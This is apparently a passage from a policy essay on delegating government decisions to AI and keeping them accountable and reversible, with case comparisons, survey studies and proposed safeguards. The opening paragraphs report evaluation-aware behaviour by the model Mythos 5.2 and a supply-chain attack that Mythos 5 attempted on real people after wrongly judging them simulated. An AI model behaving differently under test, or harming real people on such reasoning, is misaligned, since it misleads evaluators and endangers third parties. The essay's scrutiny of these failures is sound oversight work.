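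A model may behave the same whether it only considers that it might be in a test or recognises that it is in one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examined what Anthropic had published on this subject. In 43% of the company's audit transcripts, evidence from inside Mythos 5.2 linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made. For three earlier models, the share was between 32% and 36%. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so nobody can use the figure to correct the test results.

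Models can also mistake real events for tests. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had no part in the evaluation. Such an attack slips malicious code into software that other people use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

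Newer models have behaved better in such tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from training or from the models' awareness that they are being tested. An overseer deciding whether to extend a system's authority would need to know which explanation is right.

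Results from real work are better evidence than tests, provided that people can check them. A benefit agency could have independent caseworkers redecide a random sample of claims and count how often tribunals overturned the system's decisions. After some years, the agency would know a good deal about how the system handled benefit claims. It would learn much less about how the system would handle decisions on war or the constitution, which are rare and whose effects may take decades to appear. It would also learn little about how the system would behave once nobody could switch it off, because all the results would come from a period when people still had that power.

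## Warning signs that recur across the cases

No government has yet handed power to AI systems that its officials cannot check, so the evidence about recovering authority comes from earlier and smaller transfers. Some governments recovered a power within two years, while others needed decades or have not recovered it, and some of the harm was permanent.

### Thirteen transfers compared

| Case | Who gave the power | Who could take it back | On what condition | Whether it happened, and when | What could not be repaired |
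|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's guarantees | The junta, in its own constitution | Congress | Special majorities | Yes, 8 to 32 years after the handover | Laws blocked in the meantime |
| Poland's reserved seats | Government and Solidarity | Voters | A fully free election | Yes, after about two years | Little |
| South Africa's shared cabinet | National Party and ANC | Nobody needed to act | Expiry after five years | Yes, early | Disputed |
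| TVA's farm programme | The agency's board, informally | The board | None stated | Not by 1949 | Help that tenants and Black farmers never got |
| Bank of England | Parliament | Parliament | An ordinary Act | No, after 28 years | Savings eroded by inflation in 2022 (blame disputed) |
| European Central Bank | Member states | All member states together | A treaty change | No | Jobs lost in the euro crisis (blame disputed) |
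| Washington, DC | Congress | Congress, or the board itself | Credit and four balanced budgets | Yes, after six years | Six years of reduced self-government |
| Flint | Michigan's governor | The governor, or the council after 18 months | End of the financial emergency | Yes, but full power took three more years | Children's exposure to lead |
| Puerto Rico | Congress | Congress, or the board itself | Credit and four balanced budgets | No, after ten years | Ten years of reduced self-government |
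| Robodebt | Ministers and officials | The minister | None | Yes, after more than four years | Deaths connected with the debts |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The tax authority, with the courts' approval | The authority, courts or parliament | None | Yes, 2 years 7 months after an internal warning | Homes and years lost to debt |
| Albania's AI minister | The president's decree | The prime minister | None | Untested, since little power has moved | Nothing known |
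| UAE's AI agents | The Cabinet | The Cabinet | None published | No, after almost eight months | Unknown |

The legal difficulty of taking a power back did not predict how long it took. An Australian minister could have ended Robodebt with an announcement, while Poland's reserved seats were part of a formal settlement with a regime that still controlled the army. Yet Poland got rid of the seats in about half the time it took Australia to end Robodebt. Chileans knew which guarantees they wanted to remove but lacked the votes. The Australians who could have stopped Robodebt either did not know it was unlawful or had reasons not to ask. A ministry that adopts an AI system will usually be closer to the Australian position.

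How long a delegation lasts is also a poor guide to the damage it does. Chile's electoral rule lasted 26 years, but a single statute replaced it. Flint used river water for less than 18 months, but nobody can undo its children's exposure to lead. The worst permanent harm came from decisions about people's health and household income.

Six features recur often enough to serve as warning signs. Each also appears in at least one case where it did little harm, and these exceptions help show when the feature matters.

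### Exit judged by the body that would lose power

Puerto Rico's oversight board says public debt has fallen from over $70 billion to $37 billion (Morales, *Puerto Rico Debt and Oversight Board Explained*, 2026). The same board decides when the island's finances are healthy enough for the board to leave. In Chile, the right had enough seats to veto the removal of its own guarantees. The UAE's plan has a similar weakness, because the team that introduces an AI agent also sets the indicators used to judge it.

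Washington's control board counts against treating self-judged exit as a warning sign. Like Puerto Rico's board, it was responsible for certifying that the conditions for its own exit had been met. Those conditions were nearly the same as Puerto Rico's, but Washington's circumstances were easier, and its board left after six years. Self-judged exit seems to cause the most trouble when the test is hard to pass or leaves room for interpretation, as "adequate" access to credit does.

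### Consultation without a veto

Flint's manager could ignore the council's vote to stop using the river, and the farmers' associations in the Tennessee Valley had no say in the TVA's main choices. In both places officials could point to a local body that took part, although its objections did not stop any decisions.

Being consulted without a veto is more worrying for people who have no other way to end the delegation. Members of Parliament question the Bank of England's rate-setters in public but, by design, cannot block a rate rise. Parliament as a whole can still repeal the Bank's independence, whereas Flint's residents could not dismiss the manager or the state legislature that had empowered him.

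### A nominal decision-maker who cannot refuse

If Puerto Rico's legislature fails to adopt a budget that satisfies the board, the law treats it as having approved the board's version. Italy's parliament voted for Monti's reforms while the country's borrowing depended on the European Central Bank. In each case, an elected body is on record as approving a decision over which it had little real choice. An Albanian tender committee could end up in the same position if overruling Diella looked suspicious.

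The Dutch student-grants officials who pressed a button to accept the computer's decision had just as little influence, but no disaster like the childcare scandal followed. Their computer applied fixed rules, which a court could compare with the statute. Token human approval is less dangerous if someone outside the agency can still check the decision.

### Success measured by adoption or savings

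The UAE assesses ministers on how quickly they adopt AI agents. The Australian government counted Robodebt's savings in its budgets before the scheme had made any. Both practices give officials a reason to overlook mistakes. A UAE manager who pauses a faulty agent lowers her own score. Australian officials launched Robodebt even though most people in the pilot had not answered the scheme's letters.

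Albania also set an ambitious target for AI in procurement, but by November 2026 it was only ready to start building the system. A target alone may therefore not be enough to make people rush. It becomes more dangerous when careers or budgets depend on meeting it.

### The burden of proof placed on the affected person

Robodebt and the Dutch childcare rule both made people prove that they did not owe money. This is unfair to people with poor records. It also hides the agency's errors, because someone who owes nothing but cannot find an old payslip looks the same in the statistics as someone who owes the money.

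Asking for proof is sometimes reasonable. The second Robodebt settlement requires documents from people who want an individual assessment. They are claiming money from a limited, shared fund, whereas under Robodebt the state took money from people based on its own guess.

### Repeal followed by re-enactment

Michigan's legislature replaced the emergency manager law within weeks after voters rejected it, in a form that ruled out another referendum. Robodebt also continued despite defeats, though less formally, as the department kept averaging incomes while repeatedly losing in the tribunal.

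Chile's politicians also tried again after voters rejected a draft constitution in 2022, but they wrote a substantially different text and put it to another vote, which they lost. That kind of persistence is ordinary politics. Michigan's legislature, by contrast, made it much harder for voters to refuse a second time, and Australia's department kept the tribunal's reasoning from other claimants.

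### Where the cases differ

The Chilean right and the Tennessee Valley's agricultural colleges used their power to protect their own interests. Robodebt's software had no interests and did nothing to prolong the scheme. Officials who wanted savings and feared embarrassment resisted ending it. The warning signs for present-day systems therefore mostly concern the agency and the vendor. An AI system that pursued its own aims would be more like the colleges, and could be much harder to remove.

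Democracies did not always recover power quickly. Chile's elected governments were slow partly because they obeyed a constitution written by a dictatorship, while the UAE's Cabinet could cancel its programme immediately, without anyone else's approval. Democracies were better at discovering mistakes. Independent researchers tested Flint's water, and a Royal Commission obtained the Robodebt emails, whereas an autocracy that punishes critics may never learn that it has a problem. Even in the democracies, much of the harm had become permanent by the time the mistakes were discovered.

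Some goals are also much easier to check than others. Anyone can compare the inflation rate with the Bank of England's target. A balanced budget is measurable, but it covers only part of what a city government does, so Flint's accounts could improve while its water got worse. Benefit decisions fall in between. An independent caseworker can check whether a refusal followed the statute, but people disagree about how generous the statute should be, so they would also disagree about whether an AI system that changed the rules had succeeded. That makes it hard to agree in advance on a test for ending its authority.

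### Wuttke and colleagues' experiment

Most of these signs concern institutions, but Wuttke and colleagues tested how ordinary people react when they learn of similar problems. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in a British sample recruited through an online panel. Each participant read three short descriptions of how a government might work, one each on tax returns, welfare claims and bail. The researchers randomly chose one of five versions of each description.

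The first version described human officials who were slow and sometimes inconsistent. The second described an AI system that did the work faster and, in the welfare and bail scenarios, more consistently. The other three repeated those benefits and added a problem:

- Dependence: in the tax scenario, the agency had laid off many of its auditors, and when the AI system made systematic errors nobody had the expertise to find the cause.
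- Contestability: people could hardly challenge a decision, and in the tax and welfare scenarios the AI system was the first to review objections to its own work.
- Assessability: the manufacturer kept the system's criteria secret, and even the agency did not know how it reached decisions.

After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control over its decisions, both on a scale from 1 to 7. They also said whether the state should use more AI, less or about the same.

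| Version | Trust in government | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependence | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits but hard to contest | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits but hard to assess | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Describing the benefits raised trust by half a point, though trust stayed below the middle of the scale. The description also made people feel less in control. Adding any of the three problems cancelled the gain and left trust lower than under human officials. After the dependence version, 81.6% of answers were on the "losing control" side of the scale.

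Wuttke and colleagues interpret this as support for "failure by success", their term for good performance that leads to delegation that is hard to supervise or reverse. They expect public trust to rise with early results and fall once wider use makes the problems visible.

The experiment supports parts of this story, since people responded well to the benefits and badly to the problems. It did not follow anyone over time, so it cannot show that the first reaction turns into the second. One result complicates the theory, because only 23% of people who read about AI's benefits wanted the state to use more AI, compared with 45.4% of those who read about human officials. Perhaps the first group thought the government described already used enough. Either way, success did not create public demand for further expansion, so the pressure to expand would have to come from governments or vendors.

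The descriptions of the problems were also stark. In the dependence version of the tax and welfare scenarios, errors had already happened and the agency was "at the mercy of the AI system". The human version had delays and mistakes but no comparable breakdown. People might react just as badly to a human bureaucracy that nobody could understand, challenge or replace, but the experiment did not include one.

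The results for welfare alone are weaker than the overall averages. The benefits raised trust more there than in the other two subjects, by 0.67 points. But the falls in trust after the dependence and contestability versions were too small to rule out chance, as was the rise in felt loss of control after the benefits version. Each subject supplied only a third of the answers, which makes small effects harder to detect. All three problems still increased the felt loss of control by more than a point.

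Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. The sample resembled the British population in age, sex and party but was not random. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and people who deal with a real agency for years may get used to a system or become angrier with it.

### Newer studies of public attitudes

Other research suggests that people's acceptance of AI depends heavily on the role it would play. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without supervision on parole, loans, hiring, college admission or medical priority. About a quarter would let it assist with parole decisions, and a third with hiring. But between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involvement at all.

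An experiment in Germany found less resistance to AI that advises politicians. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 people about choosing sites for wind turbines. Some read about a process run by people alone, and others about one in which AI supported the politicians. The human process scored slightly higher on input legitimacy, but the researchers detected no difference in how people judged the procedure or the results. Presenting energy as a security threat made no detectable difference either. In an earlier German experiment by Starke and Lünich, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), participants consistently saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

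These findings matter for agencies that gradually expand an AI system's role. Public acceptance of software that flags files for a caseworker does not imply acceptance of software that refuses claims, even if the ministry considers the change a minor upgrade.

People also expect more from AI's results than from its fairness. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (OECD, 2026) draws on a 2025 survey across OECD member countries. On average, 43% of respondents were confident that government use of AI would bring better-tailored services and 42% that it would reduce costs, but only 35% expected fair treatment and 34% openness about its use. 35% of people were confident of none of the six good outcomes in the survey. Governments can therefore most easily claim output legitimacy for AI, which is legitimacy based on results.

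Some surveys seem to point the other way. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, runs regular international surveys of about 1,000 people each. In CIP's *How the World Lives with AI*, 58% trusted AI chatbots more than they trusted their elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than those representatives do. YouGov found that 66% of Britons would never trust AI to make political decisions. The samples differ, but CIP also asked people to compare AI with politicians, whom many of them dislike, while YouGov asked about AI on its own.

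A team led from the University of Exeter asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they thought discrimination was in public-sector hiring, by AI and by human recruiters. People who considered AI first became more worried about the human recruiters, while those who considered the humans first became less worried about AI, according to the university's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*. A government could therefore get quite different levels of support for the same system by changing the order of its questions.

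People can also value practical benefits more than human involvement. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* describes an older British experiment on visas and parking permits, in which cost and accuracy mattered more to the 2,143 participants than whether a person took part. This fits the first half of "failure by success", in which people accept a system because it works.

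All these studies measure legitimacy only as a belief, and a popular system may still treat a minority of claimants unlawfully.

### Failures attract more study than successes

Inferring warning signs mainly from scandals is risky because the same signs may be present in systems that worked but were studied less. Robodebt is unusually well documented because it went badly enough to justify a Royal Commission. A system that pays the right benefits on time gets no public inquiry, and few researchers request its internal emails.

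Suppose governments have made 1,000 delegations and 100 of them failed. Researchers study only the failures and find a particular sign in 90. If half of the 900 successes had the same sign, 540 delegations had it and 90 of those failed, or one in six. Of the 460 without it, only 10 failed, or one in 46. The sign would be useful, even though most delegations that had it turned out well. But if 810 of the successes had the sign, the failure rate would be one in ten with or without it, so the sign would be worthless. Researchers who study only the failures cannot tell which of these is the case.

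The counterexamples above help somewhat, but thirteen cases chosen largely because they left good records cannot show how often systems fail. Neither can media reports. The OECD tracks AI incidents covered by news outlets, and in January 2026 it classed 115 of 599 as concerning government, security or defence. Nobody knows how many government systems ran without incident that month. The number of recorded incidents has been rising steadily, which could reflect worse systems, more systems or more interest from journalists.

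Research can also miss quiet failures. Robodebt attracted little public criticism for more than a year while the department was raising false debts. A system may look like a success for much longer if its victims do not know that it has wronged them or are afraid to complain.

The best model for future work is Albertus and Menaldo's study of inherited constitutions, which began with a list of every transition to democracy since 1800 that met its definition, regardless of what happened afterwards. Researchers could study automated decisions the same way if they had a complete list of the systems in use, but the gaps in the Dutch national register show that governments may be far from providing one.

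## Rules that could keep a delegation accountable and reversible

A legislature can guard against many of these warning signs in the statute that lets an agency use an AI system. Suppose the benefit agency is about to let a system issue decisions on disability claims. The safeguards below are roughly in the order a legislature would need them, but the early ones often depend on the later ones. For example, the legislature cannot let a delegation expire if nobody is left who can decide claims without the system.

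### A statute that names the power and the official

The statute should say which decisions the system may make, whether it may change its own rules, and who is responsible for the results. Germany's general administrative procedure law has allowed fully automated decisions since 2017, but only if another law permits them and the decision leaves no room for discretion. A disability claim usually needs judgement, so under that rule a person would have to decide it. The drawback is that the agency cannot automate the cases that take its staff longest. Germany has looser rules for taxes and social benefits, where the savings are larger.

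Australian law shows why naming an official is not enough. Its social security legislation lets the head of the department use computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the head's own. That provision was in force throughout Robodebt, and it settled who was legally responsible without making anyone check that the debts were lawful. A stronger rule would require the named official to sign and publish the legal basis for the system before launch and after every major change.

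The statute also has to settle the main trade-offs. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, describes an "oversight fallacy", in which officials review a system's outputs after its designers have fixed its objectives. In the benefit agency, somebody has to decide how many valid claims it will refuse in order to stop one improper payment. If neither Parliament nor the minister decides this, a vendor's engineer will. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that responsibility disappears into AI systems only when institutions are badly designed, and that clear lines of human accountability can prevent this.

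### When a recommendation counts as a decision

An agency could avoid such a statute by having a caseworker sign whatever the system recommends. European data protection law partly prevents this. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, unless a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and protects the person's interests.

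SCHUFA, a German company, sells credit scores to banks, which then decide whether to lend. The EU's highest court ruled in December 2023 that the score itself is an automated decision if the bank gives it a "determining role", according to the Court of Justice's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The ruling depended on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

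By the same reasoning, an agency whose caseworkers accept nearly every recommendation may be making automated decisions, even if the caseworkers officially make them. A claimant would need the acceptance rate to prove this, and only the agency has that figure, so the statute should require the agency to publish it.

The EU may loosen Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi then welcomed a draft from the member states that appeared to drop the change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

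Britain has already relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Those limits would matter for a disability claim, which depends on health records. Organisations must tell people about an automated decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as automated unless a person was meaningfully involved, so a decision should still count as automated if a caseworker only presses a button.

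### Bargaining power for the people affected

Claimants have bargaining power if the agency needs their agreement, or at least has to wait for it. In Germany, for example, a company that wants to install technology capable of monitoring its staff needs the works council's consent, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides cannot agree.

A legislature could give a claimants' body a weaker version, such as the right to suspend a change to the system for 60 days while an independent reviewer examines it. The legislature could overrule the body, but only by a public vote. Suspensions would sometimes delay changes that help claimants. The body could also come to depend on the agency for money and information, or a well-organised group could dominate it, as the farm colleges did in the Tennessee Valley. Disabled claimants are harder to organise than factory workers, so the state would have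 to pay for advisers whom the agency does not choose.

The EU's AI Act, its main law on AI, gives affected people much less. Under *Article 27*, as amended in 2026, a public body must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system and how anyone can complain. The body sends the results to a regulator and updates the assessment if it thinks something has changed. But the body writes the assessment itself, and the article gives claimants no right to take part or to block the system. Employees get little more, since *Article 26* requires employers to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but not to get their agreement.

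### True reasons and an appeal that reaches other cases

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws lessons from US administrative law, because legislatures and courts have long had to oversee agencies that know more than they do. Judges often cannot tell whether an expert agency reached the right answer, but they can check whether it considered the evidence, followed the required procedure and gave its true reasons instead of inventing better ones afterwards. Public comment on draft rules also gives officials local knowledge they lack.

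The requirement to give true reasons is the hardest of these to apply to AI, because a language model can write a plausible refusal letter that has little to do with how it reached the decision. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting models will give a better guarantee that the stated reasons are true than anyone has for human officials. The UK AI Security Institute's evidence that models are becoming harder to monitor makes that less likely in the near future.

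A legislature could act before such tools exist by requiring each refusal letter to list the facts the system found and the rule it applied. The refusal would stand only if those facts and that rule justified it. A tribunal could then judge the decision without knowing what happened inside the model. This would not expose a system that treated two groups differently while giving each a lawful-sounding reason, so the agency would also have to compare results across groups.

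An appeal does little for someone who cannot pay the rent while waiting for a decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The state therefore pays some people who turn out not to qualify, and it may never recover the money. But the rule gives the agency a reason to hear appeals quickly.

Robodebt continued after hundreds of rulings against it because each ruling helped only one claimant. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for remedies that correct the rule as well as the outcome. An agency that loses a case could have a fixed time to either appeal or reopen every case with the same fault. Automation makes this easier because the agency can search its records for those cases.

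North American rules give people some of these rights:

- The US Office of Management and Budget issued new rules for federal agencies in April 2025. They treat AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies had a year to test and monitor such systems, train their operators and offer human review and appeals where appropriate, or else stop using them. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements.
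- Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal systems into four levels by their likely impact. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The department fills in the questionnaire that sets the level, so optimistic answers can weaken the safeguards.

Neither set of rules binds states or provinces in their own programmes, where many decisions about benefits take place.

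### Public scrutiny of the whole system

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that explaining individual decisions can leave people more dependent on the state. One popular kind of explanation describes what people would have to change to get a different result. For example, parents might learn from a child protection system that they would seem less risky if they moved house. They could hardly refuse, although they may not see the connection and could not question it. The explanation would help them reach their goal but give the system power over how they live.

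The drawback of publishing technical details is that it shifts power to the few experts who can interpret them, and they often work for the companies that built the system. Pamuk's example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child neglect in a Pennsylvania county. The county has been unusually open about the tool and commissioned outside studies, but researchers still disagree about whether it is biased, and no public forum has settled the matter.

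Pamuk therefore wants officials to justify the system as a whole in terms the public can judge, by explaining what it is meant to achieve, how well it does so, and who gains and loses. In 2020, when England cancelled its A-level exams because of the pandemic, the government used a formula to set grades. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected. Officials explained that they had wanted to prevent grade inflation, and good students at large state schools turned out to have lost most. Protests followed, and two senior officials left their posts. The formula had broken no law on discrimination or procedure, so courts alone would probably not have produced this result.

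But hundreds of thousands of families received those grades on the same day and could compare them. When an agency refuses people a disability benefit, they receive their letters separately and may never meet. Pamuk accepts that public justification depends on an engaged audience and on ways to penalise officials. A general justification also does not tell a claimant which medical record was missing. The agency should therefore defend its error rates before a parliamentary committee every year and still give each claimant reasons for its decision. Some disclosures would help cheats, but the agency can publish its targets and results without revealing how it detects fraud.

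### An override that non-experts can use

An official who is not an engineer should be able to set aside one decision, pause a whole category or stop the system, and should know beforehand what will happen if she does. If stopping a benefits system also stopped every payment, officials would be reluctant to do it. The statute could provide that existing payments continue and caseworkers handle new claims. It could also let an ombudsman or senior judge order a pause without the vendor's help. Some pauses would be false alarms, and the agency would overpay some people while a pause lasted.

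Under *Article 14* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar control. The Act also requires an agency using such a system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If the agency has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the regulator.

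These duties are not yet in force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the group that includes benefit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. That date comes from the rule on systems already in use or on the market. An agency that installs a system before December 2027 and does not significantly redesign it may have almost three extra years to comply.

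### Whether human reviewers catch errors

In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Such policies can do harm because they make a faulty system look safe. Green proposed that an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses the system, and submit that evidence to public review.

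Recent experiments largely support Green's doubts. In 2025, Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre reported a study of 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants followed advice from a discriminatory AI system as often as advice from one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the system.

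In another 2025 experiment, Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggestions. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An agency can create the same problem by requiring caseworkers to justify each disagreement with the system in writing but letting them agree with one click. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors, which suggests that an agency should not choose reviewers for their enthusiasm about AI.

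People review a system's output better when they have information the system lacks. For a time, a fault made the Allegheny tool show wrong scores to the staff who screened calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though they did not know about the fault. They could compare each score with the caller's account and other records, which a reviewer who sees only the system's summary cannot do.

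The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) notes that reviewers may lack the time or authority to intervene, and can be blamed for a system they could not control. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on AI. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that this duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act, by focusing on the companies that supply AI, neglects the design and working conditions that cause over-reliance.

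An agency can measure how often its reviewers miss errors. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them. A benefit agency could likewise add 200 files with known errors to its reviewers' queue each month, and remove them before any claimant received a letter. If reviewers caught 60, they would have missed 70% of the planted errors. The statute could set a minimum catch rate and require the agency to pause the delegation if reviewers fell below it. Managers might choose easy errors to keep the rate up, so an outside auditor should prepare the files.

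### Expiry unless renewed

An expiry date requires those who want the delegation to continue to make the case for renewing it. South Africa's power-sharing arrangements had one, as do emergency orders to the Bank of England. For an AI system, the statute might end the agency's authority after three years unless Parliament votes to renew it, and require the agency to publish its error rates and appeal results six months before the vote. An expiry date also creates uncertainty, which may discourage investment and lead vendors to charge more.

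Expiry clauses have a mixed record. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended the other two, together with a third power from a later law, until all three lapsed in March 2020 because the two chambers could not agree on another extension. The clauses did force debates and some amendments.

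From 1976, about three dozen US states adopted "sunset" laws that would abolish agencies unless the legislature renewed them. By 1990 about a dozen had repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took so much time and closed few agencies of any size. Texas kept its law and has a permanent staff to carry out the reviews, and it has abolished about 40 agencies as a result. This suggests that an expiry date works better if someone's job is to examine the case for renewal. It is weak evidence about AI, since most of the agencies Texas abolished were small.

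Expiry also fails if the agency can no longer work without the system. Parliament would then have to renew it or stop benefits, and would renew it however bad the error rates were.

### Independent certification of exit conditions

Puerto Rico's financial oversight board certifies whether the conditions for ending its own authority have been met. When authority is delegated to an AI system, a body with no stake in the result, such as a national audit office, should do the certifying. It would certify whether the system's error rate had passed the limit for suspension and whether the agency still had enough trained staff to take over.

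US courts use something similar when a police department agrees to reforms. An independent monitor reports on progress, and a judge decides when supervision can end. But the city usually pays the monitor for as long as supervision lasts, which gives the monitor a financial reason to find more work. Supervision of the police in Oakland, California, began in 2003 and lasted more than twenty years. In 2021 the Justice Department decided to cap monitors' fees in new agreements and to seek a hearing, five years into each agreement, on ending supervision.

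A fixed fee and a fixed date for the report would reduce the same risk for an AI auditor. The auditor also needs direct access to records. The Australian ombudsman relied on departments that withheld legal advice. The tests need numerical thresholds, because an auditor can certify an error rate below 3% but would have to guess what Parliament meant by "adequate" performance.

### Portable records and contracts

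Schmitz and Bryson warn that a government that depends on one supplier is fragile. The supplier may go bankrupt, lose interest in the product, or use that dependence as leverage. The agency therefore needs a contract that lets it leave with its case files, decision logs, rules and test results in a form that caseworkers and other suppliers can use. Santoro recommends making vendors show how their systems will stay within the government's limits before they win the contract, when the government's bargaining position is strongest.

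The EU's Data Act gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers. The notice period cannot exceed two months, the move should normally take no more than 30 days, and from January 2027 providers may not charge for switching. The right covers the customer's data but not the provider's trade secrets, so an agency might recover every file and still lose the model it used to interpret them. Under US federal guidance from 2025, agencies should seek portable data and models when they buy AI. Vendors will charge more for portability terms, and a small agency may be unable to get them.

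Agencies also have to keep records long enough to identify the people a scheme wronged. The AI Act requires them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months would be too short for a scheme that lasted as long as Robodebt. Storing logs for longer costs little but increases the damage if someone steals them, so agencies should restrict access to old files.

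### Rehearsed manual operation

As an illustration, suppose an agency makes 40,000 decisions a month and once needed 500 caseworkers, each making 80. It introduces an AI system and keeps 100 of the caseworkers. The system then fails and the agency suspends it. From the second month, the agency adds 50 trained staff a month.

In the first month, 100 caseworkers decide 8,000 claims and 32,000 are left over. In the second, 150 caseworkers leave another 28,000. The monthly shortfall keeps falling by 4,000 until the agency has 500 caseworkers again in the ninth month. By then the backlog is

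80 × (400 + 350 + 300 + 250 + 200 + 150 + 100 + 50) = 144,000 decisions,

or 3.6 months' work. If the agency had kept 250 caseworkers, the backlog would have reached 60,000, or one and a half months' work.

| Caseworkers kept | Trained staff added each month | Largest backlog | Months of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 144,000 | 3.6 |
| 250 | 50 | 60,000 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 25 | 272,000 | 6.8 |
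| 250 | 25 | 110,000 | 2.8 |

Keeping 250 caseworkers instead of 100 cuts the staffing gap by three-eighths but the backlog by more than half, because a smaller gap also takes less time to close. Training speed matters almost as much, and training would probably slow in a crisis, because the people who can teach recruits also have to decide claims.

The backlog also does not shrink once the agency is back to 500 caseworkers, since they can only keep up with new claims. With 100 more caseworkers, clearing the 144,000 claims would take another 18 months. If AI-written applications had raised the number of claims by 10%, the largest backlog would be 180,000 instead of 144,000.

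Keeping 250 caseworkers means paying 150 people whom the system appears to make unnecessary, and a finance ministry will notice them every year. They should have real work, such as rechecking a random sample of claims, hearing objections and taking the unusual cases, which would keep them in practice. Schmitz and Bryson give another reason to keep enough people. Officials with different moral outlooks correct one another and sometimes refuse to go along with a bad policy, a check that is lost when one system makes every decision.

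Financial regulators already require this kind of preparation. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to test their continuity plans at least once a year and to have tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers they depend on most. Canada's directive requires contingency plans or backup systems for higher-impact systems. An untested plan can fail because passwords have expired or nobody has updated the forms. To test its plan, the benefit agency could switch the system off in one region for one week a year, without warning the managers there, and publish how many claims the staff decided. Some claimants would wait longer that week, and the agency should pay them from the date the system would have decided their claims.

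### The objection that easy reversal invites political interference

Ministers who can easily switch off a system may also be able to manipulate it. A minister might suspend fraud checks before an election, or threaten to shut down a system unless it favoured her supporters. If everyone expects the delegation to end with the next government, officials and vendors may also put little effort into making it work.

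This objection is strong for interest rates, although even there Britain kept an emergency override. It is weaker for a disability benefit, which does not depend on people believing a promise about future policy.

To guard against favouritism, the rules should separate the power to end a delegation from the power to interfere in particular cases. A minister could suspend the system for everyone, or for a whole category of claims, by a published order that gives reasons and lapses after three months unless Parliament approves it. She would have no power over individual claims. Existing payments would continue during a suspension, so she could not use one to cut off people she disliked. She would need the auditor's certificate to restart the system, which would stop her from quietly bringing back a faulty one.

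The objection is strongest where the AI system replaced officials who took bribes. In Albania, returning tenders to a ministry's staff might be what a corrupt minister wanted. In such cases, the statute should send suspended decisions to an independent committee rather than back to the minister's office.

These rules would not stop every abuse. A minister with a parliamentary majority could still suspend a sound system for bad reasons, and claimants would wait while caseworkers took over. How long they waited would depend largely on how many caseworkers the agency had kept.
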